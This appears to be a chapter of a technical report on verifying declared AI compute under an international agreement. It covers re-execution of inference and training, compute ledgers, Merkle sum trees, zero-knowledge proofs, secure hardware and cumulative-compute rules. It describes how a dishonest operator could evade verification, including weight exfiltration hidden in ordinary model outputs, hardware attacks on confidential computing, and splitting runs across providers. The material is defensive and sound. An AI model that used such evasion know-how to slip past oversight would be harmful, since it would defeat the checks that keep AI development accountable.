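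The method requires both sides to use the same random seed. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, and much of the software does this by adding random noise to each token's score:

z(i) = s(i) + T × g(i)

Here s(i) is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature setting, and g(i) is noise generated from the seed. The software picks the token with the highest z. Because the seed fixes the noise, an honest run can differ from the verifier's only through small numerical errors in s. The verifier subtracts the declared token's z from the z of the token it would have picked. The result is zero if the tokens are the same, close to zero if rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens had the higher z, and larger if something else went wrong.

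Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens from each of nine setups per model. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. This is useful for compute accounting because a compressed model takes less compute to run. Detecting subtler compression, of only the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

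The results were weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. The largest model then showed so much normal variation that the standard test missed both a small change in temperature and a simulated fault affecting 1% of tokens. Using the same type of chip and software as the prover restored good performance.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the theft of model weights. They assume that an attacker controls the server and smuggles out the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. A separate server re-runs a secret random sample of logged prompts. Only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible choice once the seed was fixed, so an attacker trying to avoid detection would have little room to hide data. In tests on a 30-billion-weight model, they found that the method would slow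 a theft at least 200-fold. By their calculation, stealing a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 10^-2 in its abstract but 10^-2 per cent in its body, a hundred times lower. On a million honest items, that is the difference between 10,000 false alarms and 100. The scheme also relies on a tamper-evident log. An AI company defending itself against a thief can keep such a log, but a verifier checking a hostile state needs a record from a source the state doesn't control (*Monitoring what enters, leaves and stays in a data centre* covers capturing network traffic).

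### Reproducing every bit

Removing the variation would be better than measuring it. One way is to keep the hardware and software the same. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its system gave identical outputs in every test on NVIDIA H100s, including on separate machines, while slowing inference by about 1.8%. None of the outputs matched between an A100 and an H100. Baker and colleagues recommended a second way, using whole numbers, because adding them involves no rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that produced identical bits on a CPU and a GPU.

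Both approaches require the prover to change how it runs its models. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that such changes are mostly unnecessary. When Cankaya repeated inference on the same type of chip with the same software and batch size, the results were almost always identical to the last bit, without any special settings. The exceptions occurred with certain compressed models, whose software added the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finished.

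The prover would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. A verifier could then reproduce the output without owning the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding decision of four types of NVIDIA GPU. For a model with 4 billion weights, the program matched every intermediate value it was tested on, including 71 million in one part of the model.

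Checking for an exact match can also reveal undeclared work. A prover might declare a batch of 32 prompts but secretly process 64 together, and the declared answers would still be correct. The larger batch often changes the rounding, so a verifier who can reproduce every bit may notice the difference. But Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected the results when models were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers also use software designed to give the same result for any batch size, which would hide the extra prompts. An agreement might therefore have to require software whose results depend on the batch size.

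Imitating a GPU is slow, but only a small sample of records needs checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for these checks in a day, assuming prompts and answers of average length and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Imitating the GPU's rounding as well would take at least ten times as many processors, or about 30.

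Cankaya tested only inference, and only on NVIDIA chips. Training involves additional steps that often add results in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer predictable alternatives because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. If provers used these throughout, the verifier could set ε to zero when repeating training segments. That would leave much less room for false records, but Cankaya didn't test it.

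Cryptography can let a verifier check a computation without repeating it. The prover produces a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, and the verifier can check the proof without seeing the model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one inference by a model of 70 billion weights took about 13.9 hours, with nearly all of that time spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic and only 21 minutes on the proof. An ordinary processor then checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. The proof covered five of the inference's 163 pieces, so if a single piece were false, a random choice of five would include it about 3% of the time.

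Even with exact methods, an honest prover will occasionally fail a check. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, the example fleet would have six or seven in a quarter. A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a memory error or a mistake in the verifier's own software. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Repeating the failed check is an obvious first step, since a random memory error is very unlikely to happen twice in the same place.

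### Jobs that took less compute than declared

Re-executing a workload confirms how much compute the prover used only if the prover couldn't have got the same result with less. Petrie and Aarne warn that standard accounting might fail to detect a deliberately misstated number of FLOP. The simplest way to misstate it is to submit the same job more than once (covered in *Keeping a ledger that counts each chip-hour once*). A prover can also add unnecessary operations to a job, or declare a job whose output it can get some other way.

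Suppose a third of the operations in the declared job of 3 × 10^25 FLOP have no effect on the result, and the prover skipped them. The trusted cluster runs the code as written, gets the declared answer and counts every operation. The verifier therefore deducts 6.9 × 10^6 chip-hours too many, or about 3% of the fleet's capacity, and ten such jobs would hide the forbidden run.

Baker and colleagues consider unnecessary operations the hardest form of overstatement to counter. A compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, can detect and remove some operations whose results are never used, and an AI model could read the code and look for others. The verifier can also use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its training compute, to check whether the trained model is as good as expected.

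Scaling laws won't help the verifier much in detecting moderate exaggeration. Shavit notes that a model's measured error falls at best logarithmically as compute increases, so a job with one-third useless operations would produce a model only slightly worse than expected, and many honest experiments turn out worse than that. Code inspection has a similar problem, because researchers often try things that turn out to be useless, and the verifier can't treat every inefficient design as fraud. The verifier could credit only the operations that an efficient version of the job would need, but honest provers would then have more hours left unexplained.

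Counting the operations on the prover's own chips would expose the difference between the declared code and what ran. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with the chips' built-in performance counters, by scanning the code the chips execute, or by estimating the count from power use. The first two require hardware that the prover can't tamper with, and power readings are too imprecise by themselves, as *Estimating how much computing the chips did* explains.

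When running inference, a prover can substitute a smaller or compressed model, which often produces the same tokens as the declared one. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 95% of tokens often matched even when they deliberately made minor changes to the setup. A verifier that sees only the text needs many tokens to detect the substitution.

The main counter-check requires evidence from inside the model. In Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, the prover saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's intermediate values with each answer, and the verifier recalculates it. The method detected the 4-bit version after two tokens. To produce the right fingerprints, the prover must run the text through the declared model, which uses as much compute as the cheat was meant to save.

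That argument holds for operations but not entirely for chip-hours. Fingerprints show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A prover could write the answers with a model that needs little compute, then put them through the declared model in a single pass, which is three to five times as fast as generating them with the declared model. Suppose 30,000 of the example fleet's chips would otherwise spend the quarter generating answers, and the substitute model's compute is negligible. The prover could then free up to 4.3 × 10^7 to 5.2 × 10^7 chip-hours, which is 63–75% of what the forbidden run needs.

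Checking the tokens against the random seed as well would make this harder, since the text would have to match what the declared model would have written. But many honest providers already draft tokens with a small model and check them with a large one because it is faster. The verifier must therefore assume that inference ran about as efficiently as the best available methods allow, whether or not the prover says it used them.

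### Idle chips and work that isn't AI

An idle chip leaves no computation for the verifier to re-run, and the prover could have deleted jobs from an empty log. The verifier therefore has to measure idleness as it happens. Baker and colleagues suggest an electricity meter on each server's power supply, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. They expect many methods to work, because chip-hours are a coarse measure and the industry already uses them for billing.

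The verifier should deduct idle time only when a chip has no job assigned to it. Its utilisation figure already allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data during a job, so deducting those short pauses as idle time would credit them twice. For the declared job that accounts for 2.1 × 10^7 chip-hours, pauses adding up to 10% of the time would give the prover an extra credit of 2.1 × 10^6 chip-hours, or 1% of the fleet's capacity.

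AI chips also run scientific work such as climate and physics simulations. A verifier can often check this work in much the same way as training. A physics simulation can save its state at regular intervals, and the trusted cluster can repeat the calculation between two randomly chosen states. If a program evaluates millions of possible drugs, the cluster can repeat a random sample of the evaluations. Some of these programs give slightly different results each time because of rounding, as AI models do, so the verifier needs a tolerance here too.

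Fewer of the additional checks apply, however. A simulation has no random starting weights, no memorized training data and no scaling law to compare it against. The verifier can still inspect the code, limit the compute available for making fakes, and change an input to see whether the output changes as expected. It would also need to work out what is normal for each kind of program, which could be a lot of work if the prover runs hundreds of them.

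For a compute limit on training, it may be enough to establish that a workload wasn't AI. Baker and colleagues suggest classifying it from the code, how data moves between the chips, or how the cluster is built. Inspectors could look directly at work that isn't sensitive. Alternatively, the prover could do the same task with a neural network, so that the verifier could check it as AI work.

None of these options is attractive for secret simulations, such as those used in weapons research. If the prover refuses to let even a trusted cluster repeat them, it can move the work to other processors, or the verifier can leave the chip-hours it used in the remainder. In the example fleet, secret work on 5,000 chips would add 2.3 percentage points to the remainder if it ran for 42 days, and 5 points if it ran for the whole quarter.

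## Keeping a ledger that counts each chip-hour once

A job can pass every test of whether it ran and still distort the balance, because re-running it doesn't show how many times the prover has cited it. Double counting can affect either side of the subtraction. If the verifier counts 10,000 of the example fleet's chips twice, capacity rises by 2.16 × 10^7 chip-hours over the quarter, and the prover seems to have hours it can't explain. This is a false alarm, and the prover has every reason to point out the mistake. If the verifier instead counts a job of 2.1 × 10^7 chip-hours twice, the unexplained remainder shrinks by that amount, and the prover has every reason to keep quiet. (In a physical count, seeing a chip twice can also hide a missing one, as *Counting the chips and looking for undeclared ones* explains.)

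A prover that spent 6.9 × 10^7 chip-hours on the forbidden run would have done at most 1.47 × 10^8 chip-hours of permitted work. It could account for all of the quarter's chip-hours by citing a little under half of that work twice. A computer can sort a few hundred million job fingerprints in minutes and flag any that match, so exact copies are easy to find once every job is in one list. It is harder to make sure that the same work gets the same fingerprint everywhere and that nobody leaves out any jobs.

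### Where duplicates come from

Many duplicates are innocent, and an honest prover needs to know in advance how the verifier will treat them.

| Source of the duplicate | Rule |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider and its customer both report a job | Only the entry from the machine adds hours. The customer explains that entry and adds none of its own |
| A job moves from one site to another | Each site enters only the hours its own machines spent on the job |
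| A run restarts from a checkpoint | Repeated steps count once, unless the machines' own logs show that they did them again |
| The prover submits one result for two machines | Each entry names the part of the job its machine did, and each part counts once |
| A provider declares stored answers as fresh work | The verifier assumes that the provider stored and reused whatever it could |

Restarts are hard to account for because the chips may really have done the work twice. Suppose a run on all 100,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour and crashes 50 minutes after the latest one. The chips then repeat about 83,000 chip-hours of work. If the software is deterministic, the second attempt gives the same result as the first, so the training records don't show that there were two attempts. An honest prover would want both counted. But a cheat could hide the entire forbidden run by inventing about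 nine such crashes a day, which may not look unusual in a fleet of this size. The verifier therefore needs evidence from the machines that the lost work took place.

Stored work can be almost as hard to recognise. Many chat services begin every conversation with the same long instructions, and providers save the intermediate results so that the chips don't have to process those instructions again. If 2,000 of the 3,000 tokens in a typical prompt are standard instructions, a provider that declares all 3,000 each time claims three times as much prompt processing as it did. Even when a new random seed suggests that the answer was newly generated, the provider may have reused saved results for part of the prompt.

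### What goes into an entry

Each entry would link a device's identity, an entry number, start and end times, a fingerprint of the workload and an amount of compute. The fingerprint has to come from things that determine the computation, such as the starting weights, the data in the order it was used and the resulting weights. If it also covered the text of the code, a prover could change one comment and get a new fingerprint for an old job.

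The entries then have to satisfy five rules:

1. Intervals on one device never overlap. If a chip runs two jobs at once, a single entry covers both and divides the time between them.
2. Each device numbers its entries in order, so a deleted entry leaves a gap.
3. No part of a workload appears twice.
4. The prover commits to each entry soon after the interval ends.
5. Every device in the inventory has entries, and its working, idle and switched-off hours add up to the whole period. An entry from a device that isn't in the inventory is a sign of undeclared chips.

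Deleting an entry does a cheating prover little good unless it fills the unexplained hours with a copy of another job's entry. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip store a count of its entries that can only go up, for instance by burning tiny fuses. The verifier would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign a reply containing both that number and the count, so the prover couldn't reuse an old reply. Alternatively, chips could slow down unless they regularly received confirmation that the verifier had their entries.

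A prover could also connect machines that keep no log to machines that do, and use the unlogged machines for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips check whether other chips follow the same protocol before exchanging data with them. Clocks also need protection, because a device whose clock runs slow could do 30 hours of work in a recorded day, and an overclocked chip does more work in an hour than the verifier expects.

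To commit promptly, the prover can put the entries into a hash chain. It computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash, and sends the latest one to the verifier every day or so. Changing Tuesday's entry on Friday would alter every hash from Tuesday on. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) uses such a chain for the steps of a training run and adds a commitment by the verifier. Before training begins, the verifier commits to the random seed that will decide which steps it checks, so it can't change the selection later. It reveals the seed only after signing the end of the chain, so the prover can't predict which steps will be checked.

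The ledger would be small. With one entry per chip per hour, the example fleet would produce 2.16 × 10^8 entries in a quarter, or about 22 gigabytes at 100 bytes each. Recording every operation would take about 7,800 terabytes over the same period, based on Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate of 10 kilobytes a second for each chip.

### Three machines over one day

Suppose machines A, B and C have one chip each, which gives 72 chip-hours of capacity in a day. The machines number and time their own entries, but the prover's software supplies the fingerprints. The prover submits this ledger:

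| Entry | Interval | Workload | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-41 | 00:00–14:00 | 3c9, part 1 | 14 |
| A-42 | 14:00–24:00 | 7b2, part 1 | 10 |
| B-17 | 00:00–24:00 | 3c9, part 2 | 24 |
| C-88 | 00:00–08:00 | e05, part 1 | 8 |
| C-90 | 14:00–24:00 | 7b2, part 1 | 10 |

The entries add up to 66 chip-hours, so only 6 chip-hours, or 8% of capacity, seem unexplained. No intervals overlap. Job 3c9 appears twice, but A and B did different parts of it, so both entries count.

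Part 1 of job 7b2 also appears twice, and this time both entries describe the same work. The verifier credits it once, which reduces the explained total to 56. Entry 89 is also missing from C's numbering. The six hours it should cover were already unexplained, but the gap shows that C recorded something between 08:00 and 14:00 that the prover hasn't produced.

The remainder is therefore 16 chip-hours, or 22% of capacity. If A did job 7b2, nothing explains what C was doing from 08:00 until midnight. The verifier can ask for entry C-89, which has to match the hash that the prover sent that day. Re-running job 7b2 won't show which machine did it. Both machines may have done it, since some operators repeat important work to guard against errors, but the prover would need other evidence, such as power readings, to get credit for the second copy.

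### Proving a total without showing the entries

A company may be willing to reveal its total but not what each machine was doing. It can put the entries into a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, in which each pair of entries produces a parent, each pair of parents produces another, and so on up to a single root. In a tree that carries sums, each node holds a hash h and an amount s. For a parent with children L and R:

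s(parent) = s(L) + s(R)

h(parent) = H(h(L), s(L), h(R), s(R))

H is the hash function. After the verifier removes the duplicate, the four remaining entries hold 14, 10, 24 and 8 chip-hours. Their parents hold 24 and 32, and the root holds 56. The prover commits to the root. To show that A-42 is in the total, the prover reveals that entry, the hash and amount of A-41, and the hash and amount of the other parent. The verifier recalculates the root and checks that it matches the committed one. With 2.16 × 10^8 entries, the tree has 28 levels, so proving that one entry is included takes 28 hashes and amounts, or about a kilobyte.

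The hash has to cover the two amounts separately. If it covered only their sum, the prover could put a total of 40 above A-41 and A-42, which really add up to 24. Both checks would pass, because the prover could say that A-42 held 26 when the verifier checked A-41, and that A-41 held 30 when the verifier checked A-42.

Sum trees also make sampling easier. The verifier can start at the root, choose a branch at random in proportion to its amount, and repeat down to a single entry. An entry of 8 chip-hours out of 56 gets picked one time in seven. Inflating an entry makes the verifier more likely to pick it, which solves the problem of giant segments from *Checking that declared workloads really ran*. If the amounts along the path are too sensitive to show, the prover can use commitments that the verifier can add together without opening, and proofs that no entry claims more time than its interval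 contains.

Two companies may also need to check that they haven't both cited the same job, without showing each other their ledgers. To make this possible, each company sorts its entries by fingerprint before building the tree. To prove that job 9aa is not in the example ledger, the prover shows that 7b2 and e05 are next to each other. Job 9aa would have to come between them, so it can't be in the ledger.

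This proves only that the job is absent from the ledger. A prover that ran the forbidden job and never recorded it could still produce a valid proof. To know that the ledger is complete, the verifier has to compare it with the chip inventory, the hours in the period and each device's own count of its entries.

### What proofs of reserves get wrong

Cryptocurrency exchanges have used similar trees to reassure customers, especially after FTX collapsed in November 2022. An exchange puts all its customers' balances into a sum tree, and each customer can check that their balance is included. The exchange then shows that it controls enough coins to cover the total, for instance by signing a message with the keys to those coins.

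An exchange that is short of coins can borrow some, sign the message and return them the next day. The exchange did control real coins when it signed, but the proof omits its debt to the lender, who isn't a customer and may have no balance in the tree.

A prover can borrow chips for an inspection, and it can also borrow results. Suppose another developer did a training run on its own chips and gives the prover the complete records. The prover declares the run as its own, and a sample of it passes re-execution because every step is genuine. If both developers are under verification, comparing their ledgers will reveal the duplicate. If the other developer is outside the agreement, the verifier has no second ledger to compare and needs a signature from the prover's own devices to know where the work took place.

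Compute ledgers are weaker than proofs of reserves in one respect, because no customer would complain if a forbidden run were left out. An exchange's customers have money at stake and will complain if it leaves out their balances. An honest cloud customer might likewise complain about an invented job in its name.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement about committed data is true without seeing the data. For the example fleet, the statement could be that every entry has a valid signature, no intervals on one device overlap, no workload appears twice and the entries account for at least 1.5 × 10^8 chip-hours. Proving this would satisfy the test for the forbidden run without revealing anything else about the entries.

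The work needed to produce such a proof depends on the number of entries rather than the amount of computing they describe. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, in one common type of system, committing to and proving something about a list of 2^28 numbers takes 463 seconds on a server processor. The fleet has slightly fewer hourly entries than that. Checking signatures and intervals would take much more work per entry, but even a proof that took 10,000 times as long would need only about 1,300 server-hours.

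Proving that the computation itself was correct takes far more chip time. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step for a model of 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the declared job of 2.1 × 10^7 chip-hours would take about 100 times the fleet's quarterly capacity. The overhead for full training looks even higher, as Baker and colleagues put it at around 500,000 times.

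Part of the overhead arises because AI chips are fast at rough calculations with short numbers, while most proof systems need exact calculations with whole numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the software has to handle the model one layer at a time.

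Proving inference may become practical sooner. DeepProve, one of the systems Xia and colleagues review, handles up to 174 tokens a minute for a model with 124 million weights. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, on a single H100. The figures aren't directly comparable because the systems differ in hardware and security level, but the gap is very large. If others can match Attestable's speed, a verifier could check much more declared inference without a trusted cluster.

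For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would avoid most of the cost by proving only random samples. The developer would commit to its training plan, data and starting weights, then record hashes of intermediate values at every step. Devices on the network cables would provide independent evidence (see *Monitoring what enters, leaves and stays in a data centre*). When the verifier picked a step, the developer would repeat it on ordinary chips and prove that a sample of the results was correct, using the same arithmetic as the chips. The proofs would also include a running total:

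F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t, with F(t) ≤ the declared maximum

If 1% of the steps were false, checking 1,000 of them would miss every false step about four times in 100,000. A single false step would probably go undetected, but that hardly matters for a compute limit because nobody can hide 10^26 FLOP in one step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take around 36 months. Most of the extra cost, estimated from tests with eight H100s, comes from making the chips give identical results each time. Nobody has built the whole system. The paper lists 13 open problems, and the riskiest is proving the backward pass of training at a useful scale. The design leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres and models that use only some of their weights for each token,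 so it would miss much of what frontier developers do now.

Even a finished version would cap only the runs a developer had committed to. It could not show that the developer had done no other runs, so the ledger would still have to include the capped runs alongside everything else the fleet did.

### Adding up receipts inside the hardware

Secure hardware could combine entries with much less effort. Petrie and colleagues describe how it could merge receipts from three devices, attributing X, Y and Z FLOP to the same result, into one receipt for X + Y + Z FLOP, then replace that with a less specific one showing only that the total was below some limit. The same method could turn a month of receipts from a simulation cluster into a single claim that its chips did no AI work.

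This works only if a computer can derive the claim from the detailed receipts without human judgement. If it can't, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a representative of the verifier read the receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they remember.

If the devices add up the entries, the verifier has to trust their addition, whereas a zero-knowledge proof proves the addition is correct. Both methods start from the same signed entries, so if a device signs a false entry, the total will include the false hours even with a perfect proof.

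### Signatures from built-in chip security

Some AI chips can already sign part of a ledger entry because they support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. When a protected program starts, the hardware signs a measurement of the loaded software, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's key. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the protection extends to the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA offered it only as an early release for single machines.

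The signature shows which software the machine loaded but not whether it works properly, so a verifier would have to inspect the program that times and numbers the entries. The owner could also run the chips without the program, but this is tolerable for accounting because hours without entries stay in the unexplained remainder.

More seriously, these features protect the customer from the operator's software but not from someone with tools and physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the version on AMD's processors, explains that the design assumes whoever hosts the hardware won't attack it physically. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for certifying facts about models on Intel and NVIDIA hardware, likewise does not defend against physical attacks or swapped GPUs. In a treaty, the host is the prover, the party that the verifier can't trust.

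Researchers demonstrated two such attacks in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a small device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. The encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same coded text every time, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major reason the attacks can extract secrets. Manufacturers can't change this with a software update because the encryption engine is part of the processor.

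An attacker who extracted a device's signing key could invent entries for that device. But the ledger's rules allow each device at most 24 hours a day and require its identity to be in the inventory, so one stolen key can hide the work of only one device. To hide the forbidden run, a prover would need to falsify the entries of about 32,000 chips for the whole quarter, or 4,000 servers if each has eight chips and one key. A state that owns the data centre could do this, but it would need more people and more time around the machines than it would to attack a single server. The theft of a manufacturer's key would be much worse, because the thief might be able to sign for any device.

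Baker and colleagues call the general security record of such hardware "mixed at best". In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module despite its high certification. For 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Security has improved elsewhere. On iPhones, for example, the publicly known ways around the startup checks work only on phones whose software is years out of date. But AI chip companies have a commercial reason to put speed and early release ahead of security.

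Demand from ordinary customers may help. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft report from the US standards agency, covers confidential computing for sensitive work in the cloud. But these customers want protection from hackers and curious operators, and have less need for a chip that can resist tampering by its owner.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposal would give the signing job to a separate guarantee processor. This processor can be simpler than an AI chip, and its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the chip maker's secrets. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it in the network card, where it could monitor data passing between machines. The processor would also repeat a random part of the chip's calculations to check that the chip had done what its software declared. They suggest about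 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power for this check.

The enclosure protects both processors. A fine wire mesh in its walls could detect drilling, and sensors could pick up lasers, radiation or sudden temperature changes. If the device detected an attack, it would erase its signing key. More drastic versions would destroy the AI chip by burning out its fuses or igniting a reactive material on its surface.

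Because a ledger describes past work, it doesn't need the drastic forms of tamper protection. It is enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find later. If a prover tampered with enough enclosures to hide the forbidden run, the dozen random checks that would expose invented jobs would also expose the tampering. Ansari (2026) argues for the same standard in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and compares it with nuclear inspections. This standard fails if the prover can repair an enclosure without inspectors noticing, and some Cold War seals apparently turned out to be breakable.

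The best existing enclosures protect small security devices used for cryptography. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products from IBM and Private Machines with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although someone did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

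AI chips are also harder to enclose because they can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the walls. Enclosing a whole rack together would simplify cooling, but an attacker who got in would reach all its chips at once. Repairs would also be more of a problem, since every failed part would be a reason to open the enclosure.

### Readiness and cost in 2026

Progress has been slower than the proposal's supporters hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 if there was a consolidated research effort. A forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, mentions a successful demonstration and about $4 million of funding in November 2024. That funding is well below the $10–100 million that Petrie and Aarne suggest for a major effort. Their estimates for developing the enclosure, the processor, the record of operations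 and the automatic checks total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and classed on-chip compute metering as "requires R&D", noting the lack of working prototypes. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. These would be the cheapest starting point, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating because they were designed for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

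Estimates of how long secure hardware would take vary with how deeply it is built into the chip. Petrie and Aarne think parts added to existing machines could be in use within two to four years if integration is easy. They expect hardware built into new chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when the manufacturer starts work, to displace older chips in frontier development. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who are promoting an alternative, estimate six to ten years.

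Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a 1–2% increase in the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported an agreement. By their rough calculation, encrypting the fast links between GPUs would use about 3% of an H100's computing power, though dedicated circuits could do it more efficiently. Replacing chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that if the security features in 4 million H100s could not be repaired, new chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

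## Adding up all the compute behind one model

A prover can account for every chip-hour in its fleet and still have broken the limit. At 40% utilisation, the example fleet can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter, three times what the agreement allows for one model. Suppose the ledger lists three genuine training jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. The prover has complied if each job produced a separate model, but if all three went into one model, their total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the limit.

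*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this kind of splitting "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up a large bank transaction to keep each part below a reporting threshold. The easiest way is to run the jobs in sequence, each starting from the weights the last one produced, because this hardly changes the training. A prover can also run the jobs in parallel, so that three groups of chips train copies of one model on different data and regularly combine the results. (*Ruling chips out by limiting their connections* covers how little data the groups need to exchange.) In both cases, the prover can rent from a different provider for each job, so that no provider sees more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

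A verifier with access to training transcripts can require an explanation for the starting weights of every job. Either they come from a known random seed or they come from earlier models, whose compute then carries over:

C(m) = FLOP spent on m + FLOP spent on every ancestor of m, counting each ancestor once

A tiny change to one weight gives a checkpoint a new hash, so searching for matching hashes isn't enough. Re-execution can also expose a parallel split, since the declared data won't explain how the weights change when the groups combine their copies. But the prover could use the first model to write training data for the second. No weights would pass between the jobs, and the parties would have to decide whether the first model's compute counts.

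### What belongs in the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate a model's cumulative compute for the 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act. As a general rule, providers should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An annex deals with particular cases:

| Kind of compute | Does it count? | Detail |
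|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | All operations count equally, whatever the number format |
| Private synthetic data | Yes | If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count |
| Public synthetic data | No | It may be impossible to distinguish from other public data |
| Weights merged or reused from other models | Yes | The compute that trained those weights counts |
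| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Distillation trains one model to imitate another |
| Training a reward model | No | A reward model scores another model's answers during training |
| Failed experiments | No | This applies if the only benefit was what people learned from them |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No | They don't make the model more capable |
| Operations repeated to save memory | No | This is the difference between HFU and MFU |

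The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. In this training, the model attempts tasks, and the developer changes its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. The compute used for the attempts should presumably count, because the changes depend on them. The totals in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, also include 32 chips that ran a separate model to score the attempts throughout each reinforcement-learning stage. The exemption for reward models covers the compute used to train them, but it is less clear whether it also covers the compute used to run them.

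The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But Ansari found no regime with an independent technical mechanism to confirm that developers had reported their compute accurately, or that they hadn't used distillation, fine-tuning or distributed training to avoid a threshold.

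Other definitions differ on which compute to count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. *Measuring Training Compute*, a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also leaves out repeated operations and discarded versions of a model. The Forum would add up the compute of separately trained models only if the developer then trains them further as a combined model. Otherwise, each model has its own total. A developer could therefore build a system that sends each question to one of several specialist models, each trained with just less compute than the limit.

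A model's compute total depends heavily on whether failed runs are counted. Epoch AI compared spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs took a small share of each company's research and development compute. Including every experiment could therefore multiply a model's total. Leaving out a failed run is reasonable if the developer keeps nothing from it but the lessons learned, but the verifier should keep the records. Otherwise, a prover could declare a run abandoned and later continue training from its weights.

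*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the weights unless a specific exclusion applies. It also warns that any definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose. The study recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because the current one covers too many models. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

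*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a compute threshold, all identified by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or let the finished model use more compute when it answers questions. The Commission's rule on reused weights should cover the first three. It can't cover the extra compute for answers, because that involves no further training.

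Under another Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. This protects small developers from paperwork, but it would be a poor rule for a treaty. A second company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and add 2.9 × 10^25, just under a third. The total would be 1.19 × 10^26 FLOP, yet neither company would have exceeded its own allowance.

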